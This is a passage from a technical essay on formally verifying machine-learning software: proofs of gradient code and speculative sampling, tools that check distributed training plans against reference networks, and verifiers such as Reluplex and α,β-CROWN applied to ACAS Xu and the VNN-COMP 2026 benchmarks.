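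The theorem requires a finite graph without cycles, compatible shapes, exact arithmetic, and a proved derivative rule for every operation at the values it receives. Even a common operation like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, can fail the last condition. It has no derivative at 0, because its slope jumps there from 0 to 1. The program uses a fixed convention at that point, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. If the robot's speed network consists of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, the theorem applies to every input for which no ReLU receives exactly 0.

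The team has proved derivative rules for matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax and the basic form of attention (the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other). They have not yet covered a complete GPT-style network, or the masked blocks that stop such a network from using later words when it processes earlier ones. Their proof that the translation from a user's program to the graph is correct covers only a restricted class of programs.

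TorchLean covers many more operations than Certigrad and has a precise definition of 32-bit arithmetic. It also takes its calculus rules from Lean's mathematical library, where they are proved, instead of assuming them. But its differentiation theorem leaves out some operations, including random draws, so it doesn't establish that sampled gradients are right on average, as Certigrad's theorem does.

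TorchLean can run on GPUs by calling code written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, but the proofs don't cover this code. Each call has a stated condition that the GPU's result must agree with the operation's definition, within a tolerance if necessary. Where the team has only tested this agreement, they record it as an assumption. The proofs wouldn't cover a compiler fault like the one in Claude's top-k operation.

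Without the fast code, TorchLean can be far slower than PyTorch. In one task, improving a small neural controller, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds using its own definition of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Algorithms that serve language models

Some of the code that runs a trained language model has a purpose precise enough to state as a theorem. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write Lean proofs for 89 algorithms, most of them published, and then looked for better algorithms by changing one assumption at a time. One of the 89 is *speculative sampling*, which speeds up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in one pass instead of producing them one by one.

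At a given position, let p(x) be the target model's probability for token x, and q(x) the draft model's. The program draws x from q and accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The theorem is that the resulting token has exactly the distribution p, no matter how poor the draft model is.

The proof adds up the two ways in which a token y can appear. The program proposes and accepts y with probability

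q(y) · min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y)).

The probability of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p(x) − q(x)) over all tokens x. The replacement probabilities are divided by this same sum, so the two cancel, and y appears as a replacement with probability max(0, p(y) − q(y)), which equals p(y) − min(p(y), q(y)). Adding min(p(y), q(y)), the probability that y is proposed and accepted, gives a total of p(y).

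Suppose there are only two tokens, with target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and draft probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The draft model proposes the first token with probability 0.4, and the program always accepts it. The draft model proposes the second with probability 0.6, and the program accepts it half the time and otherwise replaces it with the first. The first token therefore appears with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which matches the target. A plausible mistake is to replace a rejected token with a fresh draw from p. The first token would then appear with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61, an error that a benchmark could easily miss.

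This theorem assumes exact arithmetic, independent random draws and a target model that returns the right probabilities. A theorem about speed needs a stronger assumption. If the program accepts each of γ drafted tokens independently with probability α, one pass of the target model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 4, this is about 2.8. Engineers still have to measure the time saved, because real acceptances are not independent and the saving also depends on the hardware. Sadalski and colleagues proved exactness for eight published decoding methods, including five whose exactness had been claimed but not proved.

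Exactness guarantees only that the text is as good as the target model's own. Other algorithms in the collection save memory by discarding part of what a language model has stored about the text so far. A proof can establish how much memory they save, but not yet whether the answers remain good, because that depends on statistical patterns in language that nobody can yet state as a theorem. Sadalski and colleagues leave that question, and the question of how training will turn out, to experiments.

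For the properties they do cover, the proofs detected bugs that the benchmark missed. The team planted 14 realistic bugs in five of the memory-saving algorithms. Every bug made the proof fail, but in 26 of 56 benchmark results the faulty program scored at least as well as the correct one. Some bugs were too small to affect the score. Others raised it by keeping more in memory than the algorithm should.

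### Must engineers rewrite the system?

Hardly anyone deploys neural networks written in Lean. If proofs could cover only code written in a proof assistant's own language, a company with a large Python and CUDA system would have to rewrite it or do without proofs.

The seL4 proof is a counterexample, because it applies to C code. But it took 27 lines of proof per line of code, for a kernel that its developers designed with verification in mind. A PyTorch program also relies on a large C++ library, and someone would first have to define mathematically what each operation in it does.

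For Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues rewrote only the part of the code where mathematical errors were likely and left the matrix operations in C++. They suggest that other teams adopt the method gradually, by stating what existing code is assumed to do and proving only some of the theorems. They had removed all of Certigrad's bugs well before they completed the proof, but they couldn't know that at the time.

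Rewriting a program in Lean is also more practical than it used to be, because current versions of Lean compile to ordinary machine code. Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote a program that works out the rules of an unknown finite-state machine by asking questions about it. The program and its proofs total about 2,400 lines of Lean, roughly three-quarters of them proof. No one has to translate a verified model into another language, though the compiler still has to be trusted. Mascherbauer and Aichernig have not yet compared the program's speed with that of the usual libraries. They wrote the core proofs themselves, and Claude Opus 5.5 later added several theorems, all checked by Lean. Such help reduces the work of a rewrite, though people still have to check what the theorems mean.

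Engineers can also leave the deployed system as it is. With TorchLean, they can train a network in PyTorch and import its weights for analysis. They can keep a proved version as a reference and test the deployed one against it, as Amazon does for Cedar, its language for access rules. Or they can transcribe the existing code, as Sadalski and colleagues did with Python. One AI agent described each program in mathematical notation, matching every relevant line to a definition, and another turned the description into Lean. The agents also had to check that no line was missing. Transcribing the code avoids a rewrite, but the connection to the running code is weaker than in seL4. Lean doesn't check the transcription, so if an agent misreads a line, the proof may be valid for a program that differs from the one in use.

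## Checking that training and serving code compute the intended network

One processor can train and run the robot's speed network, but a large language model needs many. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. Programmers therefore write the same network in several versions:

- The *plain definition* describes the calculation as if a single device could hold everything. People can read it and compare it with the published design.
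- The *distributed plan* divides the training among up to thousands of chips and specifies when they exchange results.
- The *serving version* answers users as fast as possible. It merges several operations into one and often stores the numbers in a different order.

The plain definition of the network can act as the reference implementation, and the training and serving code should be equivalent to it. Engineers can write each version as a *computation graph*, a set of operations joined by the tensors that pass between them. They then have to check that two graphs compute the same function.

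A distributed plan usually combines three ways of dividing the work. *Data parallelism* gives each device different training examples, *tensor parallelism* gives each device a part of every large matrix, and *pipeline parallelism* gives each device some of the network's layers.

### Two faults worked by hand

Suppose one step of a network multiplies the inputs 1 and 7 by the weights 3 and 1 and adds the products, which gives 3 + 7 = 10. Under tensor parallelism, device A holds the first input and weight and computes 3, while device B holds the second pair and computes 7. A communication step called an *all-reduce* then adds the values from all the devices and gives each device the total, so both continue with 10. If the programmer forgets this step, A continues with 3 and B with 7. The program doesn't crash, because the next operation takes a single number and each device still has one.

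Adding up twice is also wrong, because each device would then hold 20. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fault of this kind in the training code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A second all-reduce made the gradients for some weights eight times too large when the matrices were split over eight devices.

A program can compute the wrong average loss even when every device communicates. Suppose device A has three examples with losses of 2, 4 and 6, and device B has one with a loss of 8. The mean loss is 20/4 = 5. If each device computes its own mean and the program averages the two, the result is (4 + 8)/2 = 6, because B's single example counts as much as A's three together. With two examples on each device, both methods give 5, so a test with equal batches would miss the fault.

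*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related bug in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training framework. When several devices shared one long text, the program multiplied the loss by the number of devices to cancel part of a later division. One setting replaced that division with an average over all tokens but left the multiplication in place. With two devices, the gradients were therefore twice as large as they should have been. Users and developers spent ten days reproducing the bug and finding its cause.

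Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs caused by dividing up the work in three training frameworks: 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. Splitting an operation incorrectly was involved in 53 bugs, communication in 26 and scheduling in 9, with some bugs in more than one group.

Running both versions and comparing their outputs is an unreliable test, because rounding makes correct versions differ too. Many networks train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A distributed plan adds numbers in a different order from the plain definition, so a small difference in the output could come from rounding or from a bug.

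### TrainVerify: proving a plan equivalent

TrainVerify avoids rounding by treating values as exact real numbers. Without running the training, it tries to prove that the graph f of the plain definition and the graph g of the distributed plan satisfy g(x) = f(x) for every input x.

**Symbolic graphs.** A graph taken from a training framework often covers only the *forward pass*, the calculation from input to output. TrainVerify adds the gradient calculation, the weight update and measurements such as the overall size of the gradient. It then replaces every number with a symbol. In the first worked fault, the plain definition becomes y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, while device A computes a₁w₁ and device B computes a₂w₂.

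To compare the graphs, TrainVerify needs a record of how each tensor in the plan relates to one in the plain definition. It calls this record the tensor's *lineage*. A device may hold a slice of the original tensor, a complete copy, or one part of a sum. After the all-reduce, for example, each device should hold a complete copy of y. If the all-reduce is missing, device A's copy is a₁w₁, and the proof would have to show that a₁w₁ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ for all values, which is false when, for example, a₁w₁ = 3 and a₂w₂ = 7.

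The largest Llama 3 network uses vectors of 16,384 numbers, far too many for symbolic algebra. TrainVerify therefore uses shape reduction, which shrinks every tensor to the smallest size that keeps the calculation meaningful. Sizes that had to match must still match, and a dimension that an operation sums over must keep at least two elements.

The last condition is necessary because a sum and a maximum give the same answer for a single number. But two ways of combining numbers that agree on every pair also agree on longer lists, because a program combines a long list by repeatedly combining pairs. This argument works only if the order of the numbers does not matter, as in exact addition.

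The other dimensions can shrink because most operations in a language model repeat one formula at every output position. In a matrix product, each output is the product of a row and a column, and the next output uses the next row or column. If two graphs use the same formula and move through their inputs in the same way, checking a few positions is enough.

The theorem in Lu and colleagues' preprint requires agreement at only one output position, which is too weak. A square matrix and its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) always agree in the top left corner but usually differ elsewhere. Comparing complete 2 × 2 matrices would expose an accidental transposition, but comparing 1 × 1 matrices would not. The rules that choose the reduced sizes are therefore part of the trusted base, as are the hand-written rules for operations that don't follow the pattern, such as looking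 up a token's vector in a table.

Even with small tensors, the formula for a network of 126 layers would be unmanageably long. TrainVerify therefore cuts both graphs into matching stages at tensors with known lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs do. It can check many stages at once, but each stage relies on the results of earlier ones, so the complete proof succeeds only if every stage does.

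Within a stage, TrainVerify first simplifies the two formulas. If they become identical, the stage needs no further work. Otherwise, TrainVerify uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any values make the outputs differ. If none do, the outputs are equal for every input. If some do, TrainVerify reports them and the stage where they occur.

Lu and colleagues verified plans for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs and DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048. The checks took 47 and 31 hours, respectively, on a machine with 48 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. In the version they published in October 2025, checking the largest plans takes up to half a day. All these times are short compared with training runs that last weeks. Checking time grows with the number of layers and devices but does not depend on the original size of the tensors.

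The team recreated 14 of the surveyed bugs in plans for an 8-billion-weight Llama network, and TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. It caught two because they broke the order in which tensors depend on each other, two because they produced mismatched shapes, and the other ten in its proof stages. TrainVerify also found two new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler. In one, the plan divided a long text between devices without dividing the table of word positions to match, so each device treated its piece as the beginning of a text.

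The proofs leave out several things:

- TrainVerify takes the plain definition as correct.
- It assumes that communication libraries and kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip) work as described.
- It doesn't check how a program manages its memory. A program that updates only one of two stored copies of the weights could still pass.
- It reduces the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, to a single local step.
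- It accepts some deliberate approximations if the user permits them.

TrainVerify checked plans from nnScaler, which produces the graphs and lineage that the check needs. Megatron-LM doesn't produce them, so its users can't apply TrainVerify directly. The DeepSeek-V3 plan used as many GPUs as the official training run but divided the work differently. The results therefore show that proofs can handle plans of this size, but they don't show that Meta or DeepSeek trained their networks correctly.

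### Scalify: collecting equal expressions

Programmers who compare two graphs by hand often rewrite one step by step until it looks like the other. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, which automates this. Scalify stores both graphs in an *e-graph*, a structure that groups equal expressions into classes. Given a rewrite rule such as (a + b) × c = a × c + b × c, it puts both forms into one class and keeps them, so either is available for later rewrites. If the outputs of both graphs end up in the same class, the graphs are equivalent.

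Other rules describe how tensors are divided. If both inputs of a matrix product are split along the dimension being summed, each device's result is a partial sum. An all-reduce turns partial sums into complete copies. In the first example fault, the all-reduce is missing, so a later addition receives a partial sum instead of a complete value. No rule covers that case, so Scalify reports the addition and its line in the source code. The programmer still has to work out that an all-reduce is missing before the addition.

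Scalify also detects tensors that have the right shape but hold their elements in the wrong order. For example, swapping the rows and columns of a table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Reading the same six numbers in order into three rows instead gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Both results are 3 × 2, so a shape check can't distinguish them. An Amazon framework had a bug of this kind in its attention code. Scalify tracks where each dimension goes and works out which rearrangement would make the two versions match.

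Scalify verified Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It also detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the team recreated and found five new ones in two Amazon frameworks. The two known bugs it missed arise outside the stage in which the framework builds its graph.

Zulkifli and colleagues criticise TrainVerify as impractical. They argue that its solver is slow and fragile, that shape reduction has to be adapted to each workload, that many frameworks don't keep the lineage it requires, and that a failed proof is hard to trace to a line of code. They contrast Scalify's minutes with TrainVerify's days, but the two tools did different jobs:

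| | TrainVerify | Scalify |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A complete training step, including gradients | The forward pass only |
| Devices in the plan | 8,192 GPUs | 32 cores of Amazon's Trainium chips |
| How the plan divides the work | Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism | Tensor parallelism |
| Time for the 405-billion-weight network | 47 hours in the preprint, later up to half a day | 2 minutes 37 seconds |

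The difference nearly disappears on smaller plans. TrainVerify needs less than two minutes for a training step of the 8-billion-weight network on eight GPUs, while Scalify needs 48 seconds for the forward pass on 32 cores. Scalify has an important advantage on larger plans because it treats the pieces of a tensor on all the devices as one object. In tests with up to 32 cores, its running time did not change with the number of cores. But nobody has shown that it can check a complete training step for thousands of GPUs in minutes, and it doesn't yet support pipeline parallelism.

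The complaint about TrainVerify's need for lineage is partly fair. TrainVerify needs lineage throughout the graph, whereas Scalify needs it only for the inputs and derives the relations between later tensors itself. Scalify's team still had to modify the compiler to record how the plan divides those inputs. Scalify also points to a line of code, which is more useful to a programmer than a failed stage with example values.

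Scalify is sound if its rules, which people wrote by hand, are correct. It isn't complete, so a correct graph can fail verification when no rule connects it to the plain definition.

### Emerge: rules learned from runs

Hand-written rules work less well when two teams write the same network independently. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library contains widely used reference versions of language models, while vLLM, a program for serving them quickly, has its own versions. One may use a "linear" operation where the other uses "addmm", with the arguments in a different order and the weight matrix transposed. vLLM also combines the steps of attention into one kernel whose contents don't appear in the graph.

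Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, present Emerge, which infers the rules it needs. It runs both versions on the same input and looks for intermediate tensors with matching values, allowing differences of about 1%. If it finds a match that no existing rule explains, it traces both tensors back to inputs they share and proposes a general rule, such as

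linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c).

A match in one run could be a coincidence, so Emerge checks the rule before using it. If the rule only rearranges numbers or does simple arithmetic, an SMT solver tries to prove it. For example, Emerge proved that splitting a tensor into pieces of 512 is the same as splitting it into three equal pieces when the dimension has 3 × 512 elements. For kernels whose code it can't inspect, and for complicated numerical operations, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs of suitable shapes.

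Emerge checked pairs of correct implementations from five families of language models and found every pair equivalent, taking between 11 seconds and just under six minutes per pair. It used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each network that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them, and random tests supported the other 22.

Emerge proves many individual steps, but its verdict that two complete networks are equivalent also depends on rules that were only tested, including the ones for attention, which all five families use. One false rule can make two different graphs appear equivalent, so the share of proved rules is a poor guide to how strong the verdict is. Tests on random inputs could easily miss a kernel that fails only at certain batch sizes, as Claude's top-k operation did. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule cause a wrong verdict, but they point out that one could.

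The verdict also applies only to the path the run took through the program. If a network uses a different formula for texts beyond a certain length, and every text in the run is shorter, Emerge doesn't check that formula. Two of the three known bugs it missed were in branches that its inputs didn't reach. The third was in the code that loads the weights, which is outside the graph.

Emerge detected the other 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones, all of which developers confirmed. Several came from settings that one implementation ignored. For example, vLLM lacked a correction that the first Qwen network applies to attention in long texts. A long enough text could trigger this bug under the default settings.

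### Measuring the rounding instead

Graph proofs ignore rounding, but tests that compare actual numbers must allow for it. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) considered a proof based on an SMT solver but decided against it because they expected tracing custom kernels to be infeasible and the solver to be too slow on the formulas.

TTrace runs one training step on a single device and again on several, with the same weights and data. It gathers the intermediate tensors and gradients, reassembles the divided ones and computes the relative difference between each pair:

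‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in A.

To decide how large a difference is suspicious, TTrace runs the single-device version a second time with a random change to the input about the size of one rounding error. Comparing the two runs shows how much the network magnifies such errors at each layer. If the distributed version differs from the single-device version by far more than these two runs differ from each other, the cause is probably a bug.

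The method works only if layers don't magnify errors much. Let ε be the relative size of one rounding error, and suppose each layer multiplies the error it receives by C and adds ε. With C = 1, the error after 100 layers is at most about 100ε. With C = 1.05, it could reach about 2,600ε, large enough to hide many bugs. Jiang and colleagues prove that C is likely to be close to 1 in a language model with randomly initialized weights. In their measurements, rounding errors stayed near ε, while two real bugs caused differences of around 100ε.

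TTrace detected 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library, and found three new ones. In one case, splitting the table of word vectors made the program look up wrong entries. The training loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from a correct run's. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. To locate it, TTrace gave each part of the network the same input in the correct and faulty versions, so that an error in one part couldn't spread to the next.

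Zhan and colleagues also ran TTrace on their 13 known bugs. It detected 7, while Emerge detected 10. TTrace was built to compare versions within one training framework, so this is a hard test for it. It also needs a reference that fits on one device, so engineers usually have to test a smaller version of the network. TTrace can therefore miss a bug that appears only with thousands of devices, whereas TrainVerify checks the full plan.

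Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, runs one training step in both the code being checked and a separate reference implementation, usually Hugging Face's version of the same network. It keeps only the network's first few layers, with their real weights. For each group of weights, it computes the relative difference between the two gradients. The check fails if this difference is more than four times the larger of two measures of noise: the difference between two identical training runs, and the difference between running the reference in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

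Wen and colleagues report that steps without a known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, while steps that failed because of a known defect reached at least 4.35 times. The first figure suggests few false alarms, though the margin is fairly narrow. The second leaves out any defective step that passed, so it doesn't measure how many defects the check misses.

Plumbline also checks what happens before and after the network's calculation, mostly with exact comparisons. It finds weights that the program fails to load by first filling every position with "not a number". It checks the exported network by training for one step with a learning rate of 0, which should leave every weight unchanged.

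In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline on five language models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of which caused no error message or obvious failure. Many of these lie outside the graphs that TrainVerify and Scalify compare:

- **Training data.** For GLM-5.3-Flash, the program left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the network didn't learn when to stop.
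- **Loading weights.** For gpt-oss-20b, the program transposed a matrix in each of 32 parts of the network. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still right. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training as usual.
- **Resuming training.** After an interruption, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash didn't restore its step count. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.
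- **Rounding.** In one setup that stored the weights in BF16, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000005 disappears. In exact arithmetic the same update is correct, so a proof about real numbers would accept it.

Plumbline also recomputes the average loss from the real training data, in which devices often have different numbers of tokens. This can expose the second worked fault. A graph proof would miss it if every device in the graph had the same number of examples, because the two formulas would then be equal.

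These tests cover only the data, settings and devices in the runs, and Plumbline's one-step check can miss a fault that needs many steps or the full network to appear. The tests also need a correct reference. Plumbline takes its reference from outside the training framework because a plain and a distributed version from the same framework can share a mistake. But some frameworks run Hugging Face's code, so when the reference also uses that code, a bug in it appears on both sides of the comparison. Zhan and colleagues found such a bug in Hugging Face's GPT-2, which ignored a setting for scaling attention when it used one of its faster methods.

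## Checking a trained network against its specification

Even if the robot's training and serving code compute exactly the intended network, the network can output a dangerous speed, because its behaviour depends on weights that no engineer chose. To rule this out, engineers have to check the trained weights.

A cut-down version of the speed network is small enough to check by hand. It has one input, the reported distance d in metres, and two ReLUs (operations that replace negative numbers with 0):

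v = 0.4 · max(0, d) − 0.3 · max(0, d − 1).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that v is at most 0.5 metres per second for every d from 0 to 2.

### Bounding the output

The simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which static analysers use for ordinary programs. If d is in [0, 2], the first ReLU's output is in [0, 2] and the second's is in [0, 1], so the speed is at most 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.8. This bound is above the limit, so it doesn't prove that the network meets its specification. It doesn't prove a violation either, because no distance in this range produces a speed of 0.8. The calculation combines the first ReLU's output at d = 2 with the second's at a distance of 1 or less.

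Splitting the range at d = 1 helps. From 0 to 1, the second ReLU always outputs 0, so v = 0.4d, which is at most 0.4. From 1 to 2, plain intervals still give 0.8. But both ReLUs now pass their inputs on unchanged, so the engineer can substitute d and d − 1 for their outputs:

v = 0.4d − 0.3(d − 1) = 0.1d + 0.3.

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 at d = 2. The two halves cover the whole range, so the property holds for every distance in it.

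Leading verifiers automate the substitution with *linear bound propagation*. Instead of two numbers, they keep straight lines that stay above and below each ReLU's output. For the second ReLU, the line α(d − 1) never rises above max(0, d − 1) if α is between 0 and 1. The network subtracts this ReLU, so a line below it gives an upper bound on the speed:

v ≤ 0.4d − 0.3α(d − 1).

Between 0 and 2 metres, the right-hand side is largest at d = 2, where it equals 0.8 − 0.3α. Raising α from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from 0.8, which is too loose to prove the property, to 0.5, which proves it without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN automatically adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

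In a larger network, even the best lines may not be enough. A straight line can't follow the bend in a ReLU, and the gaps add up from layer to layer. Verifiers then use *branch and bound*:

1. Compute a bound on the output for the whole region of inputs.
2. If the bound is within the limit, the region is proved.
3. If some input that the verifier tries breaks the limit, report it as a counterexample and stop.
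4. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the process on each part.

The verifier can split an input range, as at d = 1, or split on a ReLU by treating its negative and positive inputs as separate cases.

If the engineer extends the range to 3 metres, d = 2.5 is a counterexample, because the network outputs a speed of 0.55 there. The proof for 0 to 2 metres is still correct, but the robot's design requires the limit to hold up to 3 metres, so the network doesn't match the design.

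### Searching for a counterexample

*Reluplex* (2017) presents an SMT solver of the same name that searches directly for a counterexample. Standard methods for linear equations and inequalities handle the network's weighted sums well, but its ReLUs are harder because each has two possible cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these choices quickly make the search grow exponentially. Reluplex therefore allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistency later, and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes.

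For the robot, the solver looks for a distance between 0 and 2 with v > 0.5. It might start with d = 2, a first ReLU output of 2 and a second of 0, which gives 0.8. But at d = 2 the second ReLU should output 1, and correcting this lowers v to 0.5, which is no longer above the limit. Lowering d to 1 instead makes the second output right, but then the first must also fall to 1, and v is 0.4. When such repairs keep failing, the solver splits the second ReLU into its two cases:

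- If d ≤ 1, then v = 0.4d, which can't exceed 0.4.
- If d ≥ 1, then v = 0.1d + 0.3, which exceeds 0.5 only if d > 2.

Neither case has a solution, so there is no counterexample.

*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, and notes that it can often disregard many of the ReLUs. In the worst case, however, n undecided ReLUs have 2^n combinations of cases, or about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Splitting the input ranges instead avoids these combinations, but the number of regions also grows quickly. Halving each of five input ranges ten times makes 2^50 regions, or about 10^15, and halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image once makes 2^3072.

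A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle for every network. The verifier competition VNN-COMP includes problems that encode 3-SAT puzzles as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network could solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do. Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case, so experiments are needed to show how well verification works in practice.

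### Aircraft collision avoidance

The longest-running experiment concerns ACAS X, a family of collision-warning systems for aircraft. The design is a very large lookup table that lists the advice for each combination of positions and speeds. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Each network has five inputs that describe the two aircraft, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, one score for each possible turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 weights of four bytes each, so all 45 take up about 2.3 megabytes.

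Engineers can inspect any entry in a table, but a network could behave unexpectedly between its training points. The Reluplex team therefore wrote ten properties that the networks should have. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not be the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017, *Reluplex* described the networks as ten times the size that earlier methods could analyse.

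The ten properties are now a standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 checks, which cover four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, three verifiers settled all 186, many of them within a few seconds. Newer hardware accounts for part of this improvement.

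The verifiers proved the property in 139 of the settled cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, which means the network failed those checks. The 2026 competition also added 50 problems on whether ACAS Xu networks are *monotonic*, meaning that an output never moves the wrong way as an input grows. All 50 properties were false.

Ten properties also don't constrain most of a network's behaviour. A stronger requirement is that the network agrees with the table. For each cell of the table, a verifier can try to prove that the table's advisory gets the lowest score for every input in the cell. Where the proof fails, the aircraft can keep using the table. Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design of this kind for ACAS Xu in 2021. It needs only part of the table, and its safety doesn't depend on the network being right everywhere.

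The robot could do the same. Its table allows 0 metres per second below 1 metre, 0.5 from 1 to 3 metres, and 1.5 beyond that. The hand-checked network stays within the table's speed from 1 to 2 metres and from 3 to 12 metres, the distance at which its output, 0.1d + 0.3, reaches 1.5. The decision program would use the network in those ranges and the table everywhere else. This program would be safety-critical, but it is a few lines of ordinary code.

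A hybrid inherits any mistakes in the table, so somebody has to check the table too. In 2017 Jeannin and colleagues did this for a version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. They modeled the motion of the two aircraft mathematically and proved at which positions and speeds each advisory is safe. When they compared these safe regions with the table, they found situations in which the table gave an advisory outside its safe region. These cases don't necessarily lead to a collision, because a later advisory may still correct the earlier one. But a network that reproduced the table perfectly would have reproduced them as well, and a proof that the network matched the table would not have revealed them.

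### What verifiers can handle now

Many of the competition's problems concern images, for which nobody can write a full specification. The usual substitute is *local robustness*, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from a chosen image x by at most a small number ε in each pixel value. This property is exact and provable, but it covers only images close to the chosen ones.

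The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Its results on some of the sets show what makes a problem hard:

| Networks | Weights in each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a quadrotor drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
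| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The overall share depends heavily on which problems people submit. Nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and some of the image sets had their easy cases removed in advance.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but they use attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. A ReLU can be split into two linear pieces, but no finite number of splits makes such a product linear.

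Splitting helps a lot on some problems and very little on others. One team entered a deliberately simple tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, compared with 139 for the best tools, but solved 99% of the malware-classification problems.

Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. On one collection of small images, networks trained to resist changes of 2/255 per pixel classified 84 to 85% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and robust for 60 to 66%. For changes of 8/255, the rates were about 57% and 35%. Even on networks trained this way, 5% of 60,000 checks exceeded a 1,000-second limit.

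A verifier can also be wrong. The organisers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, because the answers were wrong or because the tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. They rejected one answer from the winner. They rejected none from Vibecheck, which came second and solved 92% of the problems, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

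These counts miss some errors because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner solved. Ten of ACT's answers on other problems were rejected, and the designers of the transformer set had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The 200 proofs may all be correct, but the competition can't establish that. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal having verifiers output proofs that a much smaller program could check.

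Rounding can change whether an output near a bound satisfies a property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore specify the software that replays each counterexample. The robot's bound of exactly 0.5 at 2 metres has the same weakness because it leaves no margin for rounding. A network can also behave differently once engineers have compiled and deployed it.

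Large language models remain far beyond these methods. Llama 3 405B has about 3,000 times as many weights as VGG-16, and all 126 of its layers use attention, which verifiers already fail to handle in networks of two or three layers. The competition's sentence classifiers are the closest it comes to language. They detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The property is that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its rephrasings. It was false in 662 of 1,080 cases. Where it holds, another rephrasing might still fall outside the box, because the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even with a much faster verifier, there would be no full specification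 to check a language model against.

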